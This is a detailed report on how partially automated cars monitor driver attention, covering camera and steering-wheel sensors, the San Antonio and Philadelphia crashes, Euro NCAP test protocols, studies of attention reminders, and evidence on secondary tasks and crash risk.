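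Holding the wheel made no clear difference in the Volvo experiments. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 people who got reminders to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. With groups this small, the true effect on the crash rate could be anywhere from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 29. But the hands-on group also did not steer earlier.

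In a conference paper, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel responded much sooner when the steering failed. Hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. Everyone in the hands-on group responded before the car crossed the lane boundary.

The type of failure probably explains the difference. A driver holding the wheel may feel a steering fault and correct it almost by reflex, but when a bag is in the road and the car is keeping its lane, the wheel feels normal until impact.

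Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that the severity of a steering failure and the driver's mental load both affected how quickly drivers responded and how they corrected the car's path. A slow drift can be especially hard to judge. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers let it.

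### If the car can say where to go

Drivers handle hazards much better when the car prompts them. When the car issued a takeover request before the same event used in the Volvo experiments, nobody crashed.

A prompt can also help the driver decide what to do. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested this with 48 people in a simulated hands-on Level 2 car at 60 mph. The drivers had no secondary task, but the screens went blank for at least 4 seconds as a rough substitute for looking away. When the picture returned, a stationary vehicle was 3 seconds ahead and a truck blocked one of the neighboring lanes. A voice said "left", "right" or "look" up to 0.6 seconds before the picture returned.

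| Warning | First steering response | Steered the right way first |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% |
| Direction of the truck | 0.55 s | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% |

Telling drivers which way to steer saved about 0.4 seconds, or 11 meters at that speed. The times were short partly because participants had practiced the task and knew that every trial would end in the same emergency. A driver surprised while reading a message would probably need longer, and might gain more from being told where to steer. But the car can give a direction only if its sensors detect both the obstacle and the free lane.

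## How do driver-monitoring cameras detect distraction, and what do they miss?

Driver-monitoring cameras estimate where a driver is looking, and the car alerts drivers who look away from the road for too long. The cameras can miss drivers who keep glancing back at the road for a fraction of a second, and they cannot tell whether someone who faces the road is paying attention to it. In 2024, two Fords with such cameras were in fatal crashes, and in both cars the software rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash.

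### What a steering-wheel sensor detects

Most steering-wheel sensors measure turning force, not gaze. They may therefore warn a driver who is watching the road with one hand resting too lightly on the wheel, but they don't warn a driver who reads a message while holding the wheel firmly.

The driver in the San Antonio crash passed this kind of check. Ford's data include about ten minutes of his trip, ending five and a half minutes before the impact. In that time his car, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E, twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted him to hold the wheel. Both times the sensor detected his hands within 2 seconds.

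Six carmakers relied on wheel sensors alone to judge drivers' attention. After crashes involving Teslas, the NTSB urged them to find a better method. In one of those crashes, in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone. Ford uses a driver-monitoring camera in both BlueCruise modes and adds a wheel sensor in hands-required mode.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) grades Level 2 systems using its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). A car can earn 5 points for monitoring the driver's hands and 20 for detecting distraction.

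### From an image of the face to an alert

The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Cameras like this usually illuminate the face with near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so they work at night without dazzling anyone.

The camera's software estimates both head direction and gaze direction because drivers can look away by turning the whole head, which Euro NCAP calls an "owl" movement, or by moving mainly the eyes, which it calls a "lizard" movement. If the software loses track of the eyes, it can still detect a driver who turns toward the passenger, but not one who looks down at a screen with the head still facing forward.

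Next, the software assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's zones include the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only gaze at the windshield counts as attentive, so the timer counts checking a side window for merging traffic as looking away.

The camera's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. If the driver's eyes are 91 centimeters from the lower edge of the windshield zone, the error there is about 6.6 centimeters, enough to confuse the bottom of the windshield with the top of the dashboard. At 50 meters ahead, the same angle covers 3.6 meters, the width of a lane. The camera can therefore detect that a driver is looking out of the windshield, but not which car the driver is looking at.

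A timer starts when the driver looks away from the windshield. After 5 seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the chime sounds 3 seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

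The timer resets to zero as soon as the camera detects a look at the windshield, even one of 0.2 seconds. Ford told investigators that the car requires a longer look only in unusual cases, such as after an alert for looking at the floor. An ordinary reset therefore shows that the driver looked at the windshield, but not that the driver had time to see what was on the road.

### What Euro NCAP expects a camera to detect

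Euro NCAP has tested driver-monitoring systems since January 2023. Carmakers and their suppliers helped develop the test (Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*). The current limits are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026).

| Driver's behavior | When the system should recognize it |
|---|---|
| One long look away | After 3 to 4 seconds |
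| Repeated short looks away | After a total of 10 seconds within any 30 |
| Phone use | When the driver looks repeatedly at a phone |
| Microsleep | When the eyes close for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | When the eyes stay closed for 3 seconds or more |

To earn full Euro NCAP points for distraction, a car must warn the driver immediately after it recognizes the behavior, at any speed from 20 km/h. It must give a visual warning and either a sound or a warning the driver can feel. For phones, Euro NCAP gives half of the points for detecting a phone held low in the car, such as in the lap, and half for detecting one held closer to the driver's view of the road.

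The count of short looks ends when the driver looks at the road for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". The protocol does not specify how long that is, but the NTSB gives it as 2 seconds, ten times as long as the look that resets the Mach-E's timer. Carmakers can also earn points with other methods of detecting repeated looks, so a car with a good score may not count them this way.

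Mirrors are a difficult case because drivers need to check them but can miss something ahead while they do. Euro NCAP gives points to a car that makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive while the driver looks at a mirror for too long, but gives none for warning the driver about the long glance.

### San Antonio: three looks at a screen

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode with BlueCruise 1.0 hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was light. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per deciliter, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

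The Ford driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 meters away, or 12 seconds before he reached it. The driver of the Chevrolet estimated that she swerved around the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her car had not blocked his view of the Honda.

The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

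The camera's software recorded the last five seconds in detail. The table compares a 5-second timer like Ford's, starting from zero, with the total time the driver spent looking away.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | 5-second timer | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | rises to 1.4 | 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | resets to 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2–1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | rises to 1.6 | 3.0 s |
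| 1.6–1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | resets to 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2–0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | rises to 1.0 | 4.0 s |
| 0.2–0 | Road | 0.2 s | resets to 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the timer never got past 1.6 seconds. The software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. A 3-second limit on single looks would not have caught him during this period either, because each look was shorter than the 2 seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum.

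An image from 2 seconds before the impact, in the middle of the driver's longest look at the screen, shows his head facing forward and turned only slightly to the right. A system that tracked only his head might not have detected that he was looking at the screen.

The Ford driver's glances at the road were too short to be of much use. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. On a quiet highway at night, the Ford driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

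An algorithm that accounts for earlier glances would have reacted. If the simplified AttenD attention buffer had been full at the start of the table, it would have run empty 2.2 seconds before the impact. The Ford was then about 73 meters from the Honda, too close to stop but perhaps far enough to slow down or swerve.

### Would a stricter limit have caught him earlier?

The Mach-E gave the driver visual and audible alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after he had looked away for 5 or 8 seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 meters ahead and already in view. He presumably looked up, because the alerts did not become more urgent, but three seconds after the alert he was looking at the screen.

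The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would be well above Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in 30. Investigators reached this estimate by adding the 4 seconds in the table to the two longer glances away that had set off the alerts.

However, only about 1 second of the first long look fell within those 30 seconds. The look triggered an alert 29 seconds before the impact, so it must have started 34 to 37 seconds before the impact. The documented total for the last 30 seconds is therefore 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit. The driver may also have looked away at times that Ford's data do not cover.

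Both long looks fall within the 30 seconds before the second alert and total 10 to 16 seconds. A system that only added up his looks would have reached its limit by then. But we cannot tell from the record whether he looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two alerts, which would have restarted the count.

The same uncertainty applies to the 3 seconds after the second alert. If he looked at the road for 2 of them, the count would have restarted, and the 4 seconds in the table would not have been enough to trigger another warning. If he only glanced up, a system that resets after 2 seconds of looking at the road would have kept his earlier looks away from the road in the count, and the car could have kept warning him.

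With a stricter limit of 3 seconds on any single look away from the road, the car would have sounded the second alert at least 2 seconds earlier, when the Honda was about 67 meters farther away. Nobody can know whether the driver would have responded to it any better.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, but no response

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another 2022 Mach-E with BlueCruise 1.0 hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was in hands-free mode and traveling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The impact pushed the Hyundai into a Toyota Prius stopped in front of it. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius both died.

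The Mach-E alerted its driver 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the camera system recorded her gaze as on the windshield, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. Yet neither she nor the car braked or steered. An image from 2 seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone.

Investigators later tested the camera in a parked Mach-E and found that it could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in the line of sight to the road. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, which is the same in both cases.

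The likely explanation includes alcohol as well as the phone. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Phone records contain no call or text at that moment. Investigators could not examine the phone itself, so they describe its use as likely.

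Her speed also left her less time to react. The road allowed a view of the Hyundai from at least 160 meters away, about 5 seconds at her speed and nearly 8 at the speed limit. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have blocked her view for part of that time. The available records are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

The camera could not have warned anyone about the alcohol, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. A separate Ford system checks for drowsiness by measuring how the driver's steering varies, so it doesn't work when lane centering is steering the car.

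The monitoring system failed differently in the two crashes. In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's gaze well enough, but the timer discarded most of the useful information. In Philadelphia, a stricter timer would not have helped in the last five seconds, because the camera had not recorded the driver looking away. The NTSB recommended that Ford address both problems by detecting repeated short looks away from the road and distinguishing looks at the road from looks at an object in front of it.

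### Sunglasses, darkness and different faces

Cameras have to work for people with very different faces and in very different light. Euro NCAP's requirements give an idea of the range.

| What varies | Range | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Age | About 16 to 80 | Work |
| Skin | All six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from very light to very dark | Work |
| Opening between the eyelids | 6 to 12 mm | Work |
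| Light | 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day | Work |
| Clear or lightly tinted glasses | More than 70% of the light passes through | Work |
| Dark sunglasses | Less than 15% of the light passes through | Work, or tell the driver that it is not working |

The percentages for glasses refer to infrared light, which the camera uses. Lenses that look dark may still let infrared through, so their color is a poor guide to whether they will interfere with the camera. The Mach-E's camera recorded where the San Antonio driver looked even though it was dark and the driver wore ordinary glasses.

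If dark sunglasses stop the monitoring, the car must inform the driver within ten seconds. It may then continue for the whole trip without monitoring, as long as it keeps showing or repeating a visual message. The lack of monitoring matters most in a hands-free system, which has no wheel sensor as a backup. BlueCruise partly avoids the problem because it switches on only if the camera detects that the driver is looking at the road.

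These requirements do not establish how often cameras fail. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), carmakers must report, for each type of distraction, the share of cases their system detects and the number of false alerts per hour. Euro NCAP's laboratories then check a sample of the claims.

In Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), a test driver looks at half of the listed places in the car, and the laboratory records whether and when the warning comes. For each type of distraction, the driver then repeats three successful tests, wearing a different accessory each time, such as sunglasses, a cap or a face mask.

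Three tests can reveal a serious defect but may miss a moderate one. If a system fails in one out of five such situations, its chance of passing all three tests is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The procedure also requires only one test driver, whose features must fall within the ranges in the table, so a camera that works less well for some groups could pass without anyone noticing the problem.

The track tests also provide little evidence of how well the cameras work in difficult light. The laboratory runs them in even natural light without strong shadows and avoids driving toward or away from direct sun. Euro NCAP therefore relies largely on the carmaker's own evidence for low sun and dark roads.

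### What false alarms cost

Carmakers could detect more distraction by giving alerts sooner, but drivers would then get more unnecessary alerts. An alert's usefulness also depends on how often the driver looks away. Suppose a camera detects 90% of long looks away and gives one false alert per hour. A driver who takes ten long looks away per hour would get about nine correct alerts for each false one, while most alerts would be false for a driver who takes fewer than one per hour.

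| Driver | Long looks away per hour | Correct alerts per hour | False alerts per hour | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often distracted | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 92% |

Careful drivers learn from experience that the alerts are nearly always wrong. They have good reason to ignore them or switch the system off, and will then get no help on the rare occasion when an alert is warranted. Drivers who are often distracted get mostly correct alerts, though they may find them just as annoying.

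To check for annoying warnings, Euro NCAP's test drivers also take the car onto public roads and record every irrelevant one, such as a distraction alert while they are looking at the road. Euro NCAP can raise the matter with the carmaker if there are too many, but the procedure does not specify a limit.

A car can also use the camera without disturbing the driver, by making its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive when the driver looks away. To earn the points for this, it must do so within a second of the driver looking away. The system must then react at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which is about 7 meters at 75 mph. If the camera misjudges the driver, the car still doesn't warn or brake unless it also detects a likely collision.

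If a car combines this extra sensitivity with warnings, Euro NCAP allows it to stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This probably makes the system less annoying for drivers. But the extra sensitivity helps only if the car detects the obstacle, and the Mach-E's emergency braking did not react in either crash.

### What the camera cannot see

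The NTSB distinguishes between drivers who deliberately do something else, such as texting, and those whose minds wander because they have too little to do. A camera has a reasonable chance of detecting the first kind, because texting usually requires looking away from the road. A driver who is lost in thought may look at the road the whole time. Euro NCAP's list of driver states includes drowsiness, alcohol and drugs, but not mind-wandering.

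Gaze reveals some information about thought, but the changes Halin and colleagues measured during mental arithmetic were so small that an alert based on them would often be wrong. A camera also cannot detect misplaced trust, like that of the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking ahead, because no direction of gaze indicates it.

Comparing the driver's gaze with what the car's other sensors detect might be more promising. The system could check, for example, whether the driver looked at a car that had just braked. The Mach-E's camera is not precise enough for this, since its error at 50 meters can be as wide as a lane. Even a perfect camera could show only that the driver's eyes had pointed at the braking car, not that the driver had noticed it.

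## Do attention reminders bring drivers back to the road?

Drivers usually follow attention reminders, but doing so may not involve watching the road. In a month-long study, new Tesla users learned to respond to prompts to turn the wheel, and spent more of the time around those prompts doing other things. On a test track, prompts triggered by inattention got people to watch the road more.

### From the first icon to the lockout

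Most reminders start gently and become harder to ignore. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot:

| Stage | On the central screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Drives on |
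| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that automated steering is unavailable | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

The first stage could last about 15 seconds and the second about 10, though the car sometimes skipped ahead.

The designer has to decide how long to wait before each stage. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the British transport department (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), describes the limits in United Nations rules for hands-on systems. A driver may have both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning, another 15 before a sound, and another 30 before the steering assistance switches off, for a total of one minute. In the United States, Tesla and Hyundai adapt the delay to the road and traffic,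 and it can reach 70 seconds.

A mild first signal, such as an icon, avoids annoying or startling the driver, but someone reading a phone may not see it. Hands-free systems therefore use a sound with the icon from the start. Longer sounds with shorter gaps seem more urgent but also more annoying.

Seat vibration is another option. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, a study for NHTSA, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) had 25 people do tasks such as sending email in a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu with prototype Level 2 automation. They needed an average of 4.8 seconds to take over when the only alert was a warning light, and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. Some people missed the milder, yellow version of the light.

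At the end of the sequence, the car can slow down, usually while still steering to stay in its lane. This makes a crash less severe but leaves a slow car in moving traffic. A lockout adds a longer-lasting penalty by preventing the driver from using the system afterward. Mueller and colleagues cite survey results in which owners found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far worse, so the threat of a lockout may be much of the reason drivers respond to reminders.

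### A month with Autopilot

For the Autopilot study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. They got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. The cars ran software versions 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3, which predate Tesla's 2023 recall over Autopilot's safeguards. Autopilot monitored the driver only through the turning force on the steering wheel and did not yet use the cabin camera for this.

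The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 reminders, about one every 3 miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalations per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

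From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The estimate for escalations is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 83%. Drivers also ended first-stage reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner.

Mueller and colleagues coded what drivers did during each reminder and in the 10 seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 points higher.

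After the first week, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulder and 8 points less looking at the central screen, so their time watching the road can hardly have changed. Perhaps they first studied the screen because the car was new, and later looked at their phones instead.

First-stage reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the Model 3 displays them on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a reminder, 56% during it and 74% after it. The drop during the reminder amounts to only about 0.6 seconds of extra looking away in an average reminder of 3 seconds. But drivers still watched the road slightly less after the reminder than before it, when a reminder should make them watch it more.

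The study has no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show how the drivers would have behaved if Autopilot had never prompted them. Mueller and colleagues also coded only the periods around reminders, not whole trips. Glance data are missing for about a third of first-stage reminders and more than half of the escalations, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

### Did the lockouts teach drivers a lesson?

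Four of the 14 drivers were locked out of Autopilot, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four tried to switch it back on during the same trip, in two cases within 2 seconds. They may have missed the notice or not understood it.

Mueller and colleagues interpret the falling number of lockouts as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. That may be true of the driver who had 12 lockouts, who also grew quicker to respond. But in eight of the nine lockout sequences where coders could see the driver's hands at the start, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Some drivers may have thought they were already complying. If so, part of the improvement came from learning how to satisfy the sensor rather than learning to pay attention.

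Ordinary reminders had the same problem. In 52% of the first-stage cases that coders could judge, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared but evidently wasn't turning it hard enough to prevent it. Drivers who often get reminders while doing what the manual says have reason to treat them as a nuisance.

### Complying without paying attention

Drivers could end an Autopilot reminder by applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel, which they could do without looking up. They ended 63% of the reminders by moving the wheel with their hands, 3% by moving it with another part of the body, such as a knee, and 14% by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. After more than a third of the reminders, they had both hands off the wheel again within 10 seconds. By week 4, they let go about a second sooner than in week 1.

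IIHS's president, David Harkey, describes this as a result of training, in which drivers who learn that nudging the wheel counts as paying attention will do just that. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people quickly learn to sense when a reminder will come.

In a hypothetical example, a system shows an icon after the driver hasn't moved the wheel for 30 seconds, and the driver nudges the wheel 3 seconds later. The driver gets about 109 reminders an hour and answers each at the first stage, but could be reading for most of that hour. If the driver learns the interval and nudges the wheel every 25 seconds, the reminders stop. We therefore can't tell from a change in the number of reminders whether the driver is paying more attention.

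The fall in escalations is still a benefit. An escalated sequence lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 500 meters. Several short lapses are probably safer than one that long. But if short lapses follow one another closely enough, the driver never watches the road for long enough to understand the traffic.

### Prompts that kept eyes on the road

The second experiment by Blanco and colleagues tested prompts that depended on whether the driver was watching the road. On a test track, 56 people each spent three one-hour sessions in a 2010 Cadillac SRX with prototype Level 2 automation. A researcher in the car gave them tasks such as looking up information online. One group got a prompt after 2 seconds of inattention, another after 7 seconds, and a third got none. The prompt began with a light, then added seat vibration after 5 seconds and a sound after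 another 5.

People in the 7-second group watched the road more after a prompt than before it. People in the 2-second group did not, but they watched the road the most over the whole experiment. The 7-second prompts came only when attention was already very low and had plenty of room to improve, while the 2-second prompts came before it had fallen that far. A designer who compared only the moments before and after each prompt would have chosen the 7-second version, even though it was less effective overall.

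Participants did not know what set off the prompts, so some may have looked up to find out what was wrong. Because the tasks were assigned, the experiment cannot show whether prompts discourage drivers from starting a task. Some participants ignored the light and responded only when the seat vibrated.

Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested other interface concepts in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*. Mueller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even on a closed track, some drivers stay disengaged long enough to trigger last-resort measures.

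Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested conversation as a gentler alternative in two simulator experiments with 24 people each, the science news service AlphaGalileo reports in *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*. Participants heard questions about driving, unrelated questions such as whether they had eaten breakfast, or nothing. In the second experiment, they could also earn money by solving anagrams on a phone. According to NC State, even the questions about driving did not improve the performance of drivers absorbed in a demanding task.

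Stronger signals may work better for drivers who are busy with another task. In a simulator study at the University of Waterloo, Umpaipant found that drivers who were typing responded fastest to strong alerts. However, those alerts told drivers to take over at a critical moment, and the same signal could become unbearable if it were repeated every few minutes.

### Asking for hands or asking for eyes

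Reminders differ in what a driver has to do to end them, and therefore in what a distracted driver can get away with.

| The car checks | What ends the reminder | How a distracted driver can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force | A nudge | Push the wheel with a knee and keep reading |
| Touch on the wheel | A hand on the rim | Hold the wheel in one hand and a phone in the other |
| Gaze | A look at the road | Glance up and look down again |

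Carsten and colleagues recommend touch sensors over force sensors because touch sensors can detect within about half a second that a hand is off the wheel. Touch sensors would also have spared drivers many of the unnecessary reminders in the Autopilot study.

Trains have a similar safeguard, which sounds an alarm and then brakes if the driver stops operating a control. Carsten and colleagues point out that this confirms that the driver is responsive, but not that they are watching the track. Requiring a nudge on the steering wheel can likewise detect a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, but the nudge is weak evidence of attention.

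A gaze reminder at least prompts drivers to look at the road, which they need to do anyway. How well it works depends on how long they have to look, and some cameras accept a fraction of a second. The reminder also has to come early, but not so early that people switch it off. A supplier of monitoring cameras told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a 2-second limit on looking away annoying. They suggest 3 seconds, while carmakers want longer. Blanco and colleagues' results favor the shorter limit, but their participants had to put up with it for only three hours.

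Surveys of owners don't settle which kind of reminder works better. Carsten and colleagues report that in the 2021 survey of American owners, 44% of Super Cruise users and 38% of Autopilot users had been locked out at some point, so monitoring gaze evidently did not keep Super Cruise users from ignoring warnings. Among ProPILOT Assist users, 38% had never received an inattention warning, compared with 10% for Super Cruise and 16% for Autopilot. Carsten and colleagues think ProPILOT Assist keeps drivers more involved because they share the steering. But drivers who share the steering also supply the force the sensor checks for, so they would get fewer warnings even if they were no more attentive.

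### Persuasion and vibration at higher levels of automation

*Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, a language model, to persuade drivers to adjust their secondary tasks in a simulated Level 3 car, which does not need constant supervision. The system used GPT-4 to determine whether to intervene, based on descriptions of the road and the driver's activity, and to generate short, casual advice. The researchers compared it with fixed spoken warnings about road conditions, such as an approaching construction zone. They analyzed data from 36 people, who drove for 20 minutes with each system.

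| Risk on the road | Tasks per five minutes, fixed warnings | Tasks per five minutes, language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Low | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| High | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Drivers did about a fifth fewer tasks overall with the language model than with the fixed warnings, but nearly twice as many when the risk was high. Xiang and colleagues present this as a more balanced pattern, but it looks worse for safety because drivers with the fixed warnings put their tasks aside at high-risk moments. The assistant's tone may be part of the reason, since the researchers designed it to avoid dwelling on bad consequences. They also do not mention varying the order of the two drives, so practice or boredom could have affected the results.

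In *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University thesis, Pandey (2021) tried to inform drivers without interrupting them. Students played a phone game in a simulated Level 4 car, which needs no human to step in. Some wore an armband that vibrated in one of five patterns, each standing for an event ahead, such as an accident or an animal on the road. Pandey analyzed data from 134 students. Those with the armband identified an average of 4.3 of the five events, compared with 3.3 for those without it. The armband group also looked up at the road less often.

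About half of the students with the armband answered questions during the drive, before they could see the event, and the rest answered afterward. For the first group, the test partly measured whether they remembered a code they had just learned. The idea also fits Level 2 poorly, because a car can signal only the hazards it detects. A Level 2 driver has to catch the ones it misses, so looking up less often would be a bad result.

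### What should a reminder be judged by?

Compliance with reminders is the easiest outcome to record because the car already logs it, but it can be misleading. Compliance with Autopilot's reminders was high, with 98% ending at the first stage, yet drivers watched the road no more after a reminder than before it. Time with eyes on the road is a better everyday measure if researchers count it over whole trips and over weeks.

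Drivers can watch the road and still fail to avoid a hazard. In the Volvo track experiments, 28% of the people who got reminders to look ahead hit the obstacle, although nearly all of them were watching the road. The best test of a reminder is therefore whether drivers who get it notice and handle more of the hazards that the car misses.

Such a test requires many drivers. If a better reminder cut that crash rate in half, from 28% to 14%, researchers would need roughly 130 drivers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they could surprise each driver only once. Ideally, the drivers would first use their reminders on ordinary roads for a month, so that they had time to learn how to get around them.

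A cheaper first study could use harmless failures. Blanco and colleagues made the Cadillac drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a task. A researcher had to tell the driver to take over in 23 of 49 cases without an alert, compared with 1 of 54 with one. Those totals combine drivers with and without attention prompts. Comparing drivers with and without prompts only on the drifts that gave no alert, with enough drivers in each group, would test whether reminders help people catch errors without a warning from the car.

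## Does secondary-task use under automation lead to crashes?

Secondary tasks that take a driver's eyes off the road raise the risk of a crash in manual driving, and owners of partially automated cars do more of these tasks with the automation on. Partial automation may not cause more crashes overall, though, because it may also prevent some that distraction would have caused. Researchers have not found that cars with partial automation crash more than similar cars without it, but there is also no convincing evidence that they crash less.

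### How much do secondary tasks raise the risk?

The best estimates come from SHRP 2, which recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (2016), Dingus, Guo and colleagues analyzed 905 crashes. According to Likelier, a website that collects risk estimates, distracted drivers had 2.0 times the crash risk of drivers who were alert, attentive and sober.

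Drivers were distracted in 68.3% of the crashes, but distraction did not cause all of them. If distraction doubles the risk of a crash, half of the crashes with distracted drivers would have happened anyway, so distraction caused about 34% of all the crashes.

Some tasks are much riskier than average. *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles* cites SHRP 2 results in which texting multiplied crash risk by about 6.1. Other estimates of this multiplier for phone tasks range from two to nine.

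Studies that count near-crashes may understate the danger. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety* summarizes a study of 203 commercial drivers, who were doing something unrelated to driving in 71% of crashes but only 46% of near-crashes. This makes sense because a near-crash usually requires somebody to react in time.

### Could the automation make up for the distraction?

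The SHRP 2 estimates come from people who were mostly steering for themselves, so a task may be more or less risky with automation on. A simple model shows how much this matters. If drivers spend a share p of their time on secondary tasks, and a task multiplies the risk by r, their average risk relative to an attentive driver is

1 + p × (r − 1)

If we treat the clip figures for the Washington, D.C., owners (47% with Level 2 off, 58% with it on) as shares of time and set r at 2 for manual driving, the risk with Level 2 off is 1.47. The risk with Level 2 on depends on the value of r under automation.

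| Risk multiplier with automation on | Average risk | Share of crashes the system must otherwise prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.29 | None |
| 2 | 1.58 | 7% |
| 3 | 2.16 | 32% |

Partial automation might prevent some crashes. IIHS (2024) notes that drivers who use adaptive cruise control (ACC) keep longer following distances and tailgate less. But *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) points out that automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention already address the same kinds of crash. Emergency braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by up to half, so partial automation would have to prevent some of the remaining crashes to add a safety benefit. Only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates, where partial automation could help most.

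### Comparing cars with and without the systems

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organization, compares insurance claims for cars with different equipment. In its 2021 analysis, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, but neither ACC nor Nissan's ProPILOT Assist lowered them further. An early HLDI bulletin had reported signs that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the 2021 analysis did not support this.

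For 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% with both emergency braking and ACC. However, Cicchino found that the cars with ACC also had a better emergency brake, which used a camera in addition to radar. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no further reduction.

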